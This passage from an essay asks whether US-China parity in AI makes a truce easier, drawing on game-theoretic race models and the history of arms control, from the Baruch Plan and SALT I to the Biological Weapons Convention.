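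Goldstein and Salib want both countries to reach transformative AI at about the same time. This would preserve the balance only if each side had access to the best models and enough compute to run them. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models, because either country could hand over an inferior version and keep a better one secret. They propose a joint laboratory instead.

On cheating, Goldstein and Salib point in their March essay to New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and let each country check on the other. They acknowledge that those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and conclude that Washington and Beijing should work harder to reduce other tensions, including over Taiwan. They also expect the most powerful AI to need conspicuous industrial facilities, and think only the very best models need close watching. If they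 are right, secret development would be harder, but a government would still need a reason to let its rival watch.

An equal split is also a generous assumption, because in practice a freeze would leave the follower behind. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would cap China's progress just as its advantages begin to show. If a truce gave China 30 of the 100 units in the earlier example, a risk-averse China would value that share at about 5.5 and would refuse the truce if it thought its chance of winning outright was above 55%. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, now accept that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second.

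Some American advocates of slowing down offer China no better terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for the industry to pace its progress, but he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China's foreign ministry dismissed his proposal as fearmongering. Beijing's reaction is easy to understand, since under the plan China would slow down and accept tighter chip controls so that the United States could stay ahead.

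*Before parity*, a June 2026 essay in China Books Review, gives a different reason why a deal may have to wait for parity. It compares China to the Soviet Union and suggests that, if nuclear history is any guide, talks on control will not be credible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. On this view, parity matters because it gives the trailing state something to bargain with, whether or not either side fears losing.

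Critics in Washington doubt that China would keep a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues in another paper that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it benefits if everyone else slows down. It adds that American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. David Sacks, the White House adviser, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that its compliance would be impossible to verify. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate. Sacks was arguing against a slowdown at home and Cui is no longer ambassador, so neither was stating a negotiating position.

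Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could give each side enough confidence in the other's restraint, even without trust. The talks of November 2026 had a much narrower agenda, and none of the measures on it would preserve a balance of power. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that officials planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel, and that earlier rounds had produced few tangible results.

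Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were more hopeful in 2025 because they did not think a race to AGI had started. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between the United States and China, and many leading models were open-weight. Some of this has since changed. MacCarthy reports that by July 2026 American authorities were using export controls to decide who could use which American models, and China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. These steps can be defensive, but to a rival they look much like preparations for a race.

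### Shared danger without parity

The dangers that led Katzke and Futerman to model the contest as an assurance game threaten a state that is far ahead as well as evenly matched rivals.

A rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to become useless might risk war, judging that a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, with conventional or cyber weapons, would not provoke nuclear retaliation. A superintelligence project would be hard to hide from such a rival. The rival could erase the lead by stealing the work, and it has more reason to use force if its spies cannot do so.

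Loss of control is another risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the system stays under control, the few people who command it gain enormous power over their own country, so an American government that raced to protect democracy from China could destroy democracy at home.

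These dangers can be added to the earlier calculation as a chance that racing ruins both sides. A risk-averse state with a 95% chance of winning then prefers an equal truce once the chance of ruin exceeds about 26%. If its chance of winning is 75%, a 6% chance of ruin is enough. At even odds, it prefers the truce even with no chance of ruin. The more confident a state is of winning, therefore, the greater the shared danger it must believe in before it will stop racing.

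Only the danger that a truce would remove counts toward those percentages. If both countries kept building advanced AI together, as Goldstein and Salib propose, some risk of losing control would remain, although they expect the countries to be more careful in a joint project than in a race. A pause would remove more of the danger but would also mean losing more of the benefits.

If rival states fail to reach a deal, near parity may reduce the risk of war but raise the risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman think a state is less likely to attack its rival if it believes it can still win the race. But a race that close would leave no time for safety, because each side would put nearly everything into winning.

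In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is a stronger claim than saying that both states would be better off if both stopped, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited, which the case for restraint requires.

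Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than the technical means of checking compliance. Their argument persuades a government only if its leaders believe the danger is real and know that the other side does too. Before the September 2026 summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be near impossible. She thought Trump and Xi could still start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

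## Models in which close rivals race harder

In the footrace argument, states either race or call the race off. Developers who keep racing must also decide how careful to be, because a rival can overtake them while they test their systems. In the oldest of several formal models of that decision, close races are the most likely to end in disaster, which is a reason against parity unless the rivals manage to stop racing.

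### How a narrow lead erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hits every team.

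A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going slightly below *s* − Δ. It would then have a chance of about *s* − Δ of getting 1. If it stays behind, it has a chance of *s* of getting 1 − *e*. Overtaking is not worth it as long as

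*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level that doesn't tempt the follower to try to overtake it, or at 1 if its lead Δ is larger than *e*. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8, 80% with a lead of 0.2, and 100% with a tie.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have. For two teams with full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

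| Maximum capability, μ | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

As μ rises, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, so the risk falls. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but it seldom wins unless its rival is weak too. If both teams' capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take large risks when their capabilities are close.

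This result depends on how hostile the teams are. If enmity falls to 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when both capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. With full enmity, public capabilities and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

Two strong assumptions make disaster certain in the model when teams are tied. The first is that the team with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest cut in safety can decide a close race. The second is that enmity cannot exceed 1, so no team considers a disaster worse than losing. Later models relax each assumption, which weakens the case against parity.

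### When it helps to know how close a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model two states compete, and a lead in score only improves the odds:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning, so luck matters a great deal. When *m* is 10, the same lead gives an 88% chance. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

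More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk, since states compete less if they discover that they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added danger when states are close outweighs the reduced danger when they are far apart only if the race is decisive enough. In their worked example, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it.

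Some researchers who model technology races expect a technology to become more decisive as it matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending then soared, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere.

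Emery-Xu and colleagues add four historical cases, which differ in the size of the gap and in whether the rivals knew it:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public capabilities | High risk: the Space Race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race shows how a state can wrongly believe it is behind when its rival's capabilities are private information. Soviet leaders boasted of their missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

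Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the model's four combinations, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The danger also differs from case to case. The missile race produced a larger arsenal, while the model is about accidents caused by developers skimping on safety.

For frontier AI, the first question is how decisive the contest has become. Emery-Xu and colleagues relied on a survey in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the risk. If progress has since become faster and more predictable, the contest has become more decisive, and tests that show Chinese models a few months behind American ones could encourage both governments to hurry.

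The basic model also includes only the winner's safety precautions. In an extension, the loser runs risky tests too, as AI companies in both countries do. Overall risk rises the more the loser's precautions matter, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and depends more on its rival's.

### When equals can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether two identical countries will race at all, rather than what level of safety they will choose. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline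 while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is above 24, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable.

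The two countries are identical, so the model provides no comparison between parity and a gap. It shows that equals don't have to race, although the model by Armstrong and colleagues might suggest that they do. But mutual acceleration remains stable however large *c* is. Both countries incur all of *c* as soon as either accelerates, so one that holds back while the other accelerates gives up its chance of winning and is no safer.

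*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, rivals race for AGI even when they expect racing to leave them worse off overall, as long as leading looks better than following. The paper therefore predicts that voluntary pauses will fail, because they don't change the payoffs. That conclusion fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game.

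Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, while they earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country must pick one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < interim return from joint restraint − interim return from accelerating alone.

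If *c* is 15 in the earlier example, accelerating alone still brings a net gain of 9. To offset that gain, restraint must yield 1 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 9 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, when it would matter most.

Restraint may not earn more than accelerating, because a country that pushes ahead would normally expect to sell better products sooner. If accelerating earns 1 more per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, *c* must exceed 33 for restraint to be stable, compared with 24 in the single-round game.

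Cooperation is easier if each country can react to the other. Both might keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. If AGI is remote enough, this threat deters acceleration whenever joint restraint leaves each country better off per round than joint acceleration, which is a weaker condition. The threat fails if neither country can tell what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues see verification as essential.

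### A model with a gap and a catastrophe worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues combine the gap from the older models with a catastrophe that a state may consider far worse than losing. Their model has two states and five variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as compute and research progress. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely.
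- The cost of loss of control, *C*, is measured against the benefit of a safe win. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe costs each state three times what a safe win is worth.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is small, a modest lead makes victory very likely.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

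The leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this formula, with σ equal to 1/*m*. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as it gives up in safety. The strength of that boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

Each state then has two thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. It prefers to pause if *C* is at least as high as the relevant one:

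| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 |
| Follower | (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *P* − 1 |

The leader's and follower's formulas differ only in the term for the rival's chance of winning. Because the follower faces a rival who will probably win, its thresholds are higher, so it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to make the follower pause.

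There are four possible cases, depending on where *C* lies relative to the thresholds. In preemption, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. In trust, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable. In subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In safe harmony, only a mutual pause is stable.

A pause in these formulas is closer to an agreement that both states will proceed slowly and safely than to the halt that most proposals describe. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, the leader keeps its odds of getting superintelligence first. A follower that signs such an agreement accepts that it will probably lose, and China is thought unlikely to accept that kind of deal.

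### Parity compared with a lead

Take the case in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck matters little (σ = 0.1), with *s* at 0.85 for a racing state. Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds for this case. The values of *C* below are calculated from their formulas:

| Gap | Leader's odds | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
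| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.5 | 99% | none | none | below 4.14 | above 4.14 |

At parity, a mutual pause is stable once governments think a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. At a gap of 0.2, the threshold is 3.56.

The difference comes from the follower. At parity, a state that breaks the pause and races alone raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to about 70% and creates a 12% risk of catastrophe. At a gap of 0.2, a follower that does the same raises its chance from 12% to 32% but creates only a 6% risk, because it is still more likely to lose than to win. The follower gains about as much as a state at parity for half the risk, so the catastrophe has to be much worse before it will keep the pause.

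At parity, mutual racing stays stable until *C* reaches 8.86. A state that stops while its equal keeps racing lowers its own chance of a safe win from 43% to 18%. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the other state will probably win and is still racing. At a gap of 0.2, the leader loses less by stopping. Its chance of a safe win falls from 75% to 62%, while the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 6%. The leader stops racing once *C* exceeds 1.35, whatever the follower does.

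In this model, governments at parity can keep a stable pause even if they fear losing control (*C*) less, but they need to trust each other. Whether parity is better or worse than a lead therefore depends on *C*. If *C* is 3, equal states can agree on a pause, but with a gap of 0.2 the follower will race. If *C* is 5, the unequal states will pause without needing any trust, while equal states may still race.

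With the same payoffs, a state at parity should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too when *C* is 2, 48% sure when *C* is 3, and 20% sure when *C* is 5. Two governments that are only moderately afraid of losing control will therefore need strong assurances even when pausing together is better for both. The 11% that follows from Katzke and Futerman's example would be enough only for governments that fear catastrophe much more.

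Roussel and colleagues say that preemption is "dominant at near-parity" because the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are closely matched. Their formulas only partly support this. With the values used here, preemption covers the widest range of *C* at a gap of about 0.13. At that gap, the leader would win 79% of the time, and racing is the only stable outcome until *C* reaches 3.10. At exact parity, that limit is about half as high. The claim is more accurate if it refers to every case in which mutual racing is possible, since the range of *C* that allows mutual racing is widest at exact parity.

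*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe, also suggests that a large gap can be dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the finding as a wider gap raising the risk between very hostile states and lowering it between less hostile ones. The subversion outcome is similar, since a follower that expects to lose everything takes chances that an equal would not.

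A leader might be able to persuade such a follower not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

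The thresholds vary considerably with the assumptions. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and *W* falls to 0.7, a pause between equals becomes stable at a *C* of 0.81, and mutual racing ends at 5.91. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which is a reason to take the lower figures seriously. If *W* stays at 1 and σ rises to 0.2, so that luck matters more, the two thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence therefore makes a pause easier to sustain and shrinks the range of *C* in which equals have to trust each other.

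Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk, basing it on surveys of AI researchers that they concede involve a lot of uncertainty. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the model, the risk figure also determines how much faster a racing state goes. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, a pause at parity would need a *C* of 2.93 and mutual racing would end at 5.16. A pause would still need a lower *C* at parity than at a gap of 0.2, where it would need 5.93.

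Nobody has measured *C* for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. A 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, and 61% of Americans polled said that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence is mostly Western, and it shows that people worry about AI, but not that Trump or Xi thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

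The model also gives both governments the same *C*. Suppose instead that two equal states disagree, and one puts *C* at 3 while the other puts it at 1. The second state races whatever the first does. The first would have kept a pause with a like-minded rival, but its best reply to a rival that races is to race as well.

Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In its model, states choose once, know the size of the gap, and face no third competitor. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that risk rose when they went from two teams to five. They expect uncertainty about the gap to make a pause easier. The race in the model also ends when somebody builds superintelligence, although the loser might well continue and build a dangerous system of its own.

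The most serious simplification is probably that each side decides only once, because in practice a state can stop, watch its rival, and start again. *Agreements Have a Clock* models one side breaking out during a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a continuing race in which two firms can change speed at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

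In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk until the more capable firm goes beyond what that research can handle. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and usually more likely the further beyond that limit the firm goes. The firms race if the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (keeping development in step with safety) are both stable, much like Roussel and colleagues' trust outcome.

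Pacing can be worthwhile even when the risk of disaster is fairly modest. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percentage points a year if both firms raced at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. By pacing, each firm would give up 5 points of growth a year, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if racing brings an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year. Faster safety research lowers this threshold, because firms can keep pace with it while giving up less growth.

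In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes as far beyond the safety line as suits it, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. Both hold back only once they reach parity, and only if they have not already gone too far beyond what is safe. On this account, the follower's racing may be a step toward joint restraint, although a government watching it could easily mistake it for an attempt to win.

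Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because the effect of information depends on when it arrives. If states choose their safety level once and cannot respond later, learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry, but if they can keep adjusting, it lets each respond to a breach before the other gains much. Public tests of released models give the United States and China only partial knowledge of each other's progress.

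## What past arms agreements show about parity

The race models disagree about parity, and their answers depend on quantities nobody has measured. The history of arms control offers another test. If near equals have the most to gain from a truce, rivals should reach more agreements and keep them longer when they are evenly matched. Coe and Vaynman (2019) instead argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the outcome depends mainly on whether each side can check on the other without learning enough to threaten it.

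### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, although it had fewer than a dozen. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect everything else. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterward. At the end of the year ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

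If Moscow had accepted the plan, it would have stopped work before learning how to build a bomb, which American scientists already knew how to do. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States could have rearmed much sooner. Any country that is behind faces this problem in a freeze, so the refusal fits the claim that rivals agree only when they are level. But Stalin might have refused even with as many bombs as Truman, because the plan would also have sent foreign inspectors all over one of the world's most secretive states.

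The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is unequal by design. Five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

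The NPT shows that states will sign unequal terms, but few of its members gave up a race they might have won. Most had no means of building a bomb. West Germany and Japan did, but they were under American protection. The two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, worked out the treaty together and kept their weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes Cold War arms control partly as a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and the NPT fits that description well. Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), has raised the treaty as a possible model for AI. If the comparison holds, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what everyone else should not build.

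### The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's exit

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, the United States was building one to match it, and Japan was trying to keep up with a much smaller economy. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers also scrapped many ships and stopped most battleship building for ten years.

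Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage. Its navy had wanted 70%, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would settle for less. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The American fleet had two oceans to guard and would have no strong base near Japan, so 60% of the tonnage could give Japan equality or better in its home waters.

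The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended them to smaller warships. But many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. In 1934 Japan demanded equal ceilings, and Britain and the United States refused. That December, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Some Japanese cruisers had exceeded their permitted weight, but Japan ended the limits by leaving openly.

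Japan accepted unequal terms while it could not afford a naval race and felt safe at home, but it resented them once its ambitions grew. Equal limits might not have saved the treaty, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and had begun to pursue aims that no naval ratio could satisfy.

### What SALT I left uncounted

The best evidence that parity helps rivals agree on limits comes from two American proposals to freeze nuclear missiles. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, the Soviet Union rejected a freeze, partly because it would have been left with fewer weapons. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, and it accepted a freeze.

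The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years, meaning the silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text and an official commentary with these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
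| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Highest permitted number of submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |

Either side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling the same number of older ones, so neither total could rise. The freeze left the Soviet Union with 648 more launchers, a lead of 38%.

The United States accepted this because launchers were a poor measure of strength. A passage in the Congressional Record (1972) lists advantages that the count left out, including multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology. Warheads probably mattered most. One American Minuteman III missile could carry three, each aimed at a different target, and the United States had roughly twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union.

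The trend also mattered, because the Soviet Union was still building ICBM silos and the United States was not. In a telegram from the Moscow summit, published by the Office of the Historian, the White House rejected the charge that the agreement gave Moscow an advantage: "It confers nothing that the Soviets could not have done." The freeze would slow the Soviet build-up while the United States prepared a major new programme. Without it, the White House faced a larger Soviet lead, so it had little reason to hold out for equal numbers.

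The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, did set equal limits. According to the State Department (1972), each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States kept a site in North Dakota but had to abandon another in Montana.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had unequal numbers of launchers and warheads but were about equally vulnerable. Two hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by a rival with more than 1,700 launchers, so each country could still destroy the other even if it was hit first. The 648 extra Soviet launchers therefore changed little. AI rivals would not have this reassurance if the winner's advantage were large enough to leave the loser defenceless.

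Governments also seek an advantage from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) names disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main purposes of arms control, and uses the ABM Treaty to show the Nixon administration pursuing all three together. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, which fits the idea that a state drops limits once it pulls ahead. But the US government said it was worried about missiles from smaller states, and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

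### The Senate's demand for equality

Only two senators voted against the SALT I accords, but many disliked the unequal limits. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat sceptical of détente, proposed an amendment urging the president never again to accept lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Senate passed it by 56 to 35 in September 1972.

Jackson found it harder to say what should be equal. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) collects his statements from the debate. On 3 August he asked for equal US and Soviet numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers, adjusted for throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. By 7 September he was counting bombers too. Counting bombers would have roughly halved the American deficit, because the United States had about 450 long-range bombers and the Soviet Union about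 140. Counting throw-weight would have increased it, because Soviet missiles were bigger. Jackson did not accept better technology as compensation, since it "cannot substitute for numbers".

At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings. Each side could have a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry multiple warheads. They left cruise missiles, a new Soviet bomber, mobile missiles and verification for later negotiations, which took more than four years.

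The SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal ceilings for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it did not end the argument about whether their forces were equal. In the Heritage Foundation's account, *SALT II*, supporters thought the forces were essentially equal, so small differences were unimportant, while opponents worried about even small differences because they thought the United States was falling behind. President Jimmy Carter could not get the treaty through the Senate, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended its chances. Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that the United States dropped this commitment in 1986.

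The Senate approved the agreement with unequal numbers almost unanimously but never approved the one with equal numbers. Equal limits may make a treaty easier to defend, but they cannot help much if the rivals' relations collapse or legislators disagree about what to count.

The United States and Russia let New START expire in February 2026. The treaty had set equal limits on their deployed strategic warheads. According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in a successor. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that agreements between two states can avoid the gridlock of larger negotiations but are vulnerable to outside events, as New START was to the war in Ukraine. The two countries' strategic forces were still close in size when New START broke down.

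### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about six weeks before SALT I was signed. Its members promised not to have any biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, so it gave up little by joining. The convention provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

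The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

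Moscow largely observed the launcher limits in SALT I while secretly ignoring a ban on germ weapons. The balance of power cannot explain the difference, because the same two rivals made both commitments in the same year. A better explanation is that satellites can count missile silos, but equipment for making anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines. Moscow also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

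The convention's members could have added inspections later, but in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect the secrets of its own biological defence programme. Coe and Vaynman believe such reluctance is the main reason arms control is rare.

### Coe and Vaynman's explanation

An arms race costs both sides money, and in principle they could negotiate the same political outcome without it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains the lack of agreements, because a state can let its rival inspect its bases. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

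Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating on an agreement, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If no level of monitoring meets both, the states will not reach an agreement.

They formalise this with two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A watches it. If one ignores a small discount for the future, B has no reason to cheat when

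(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

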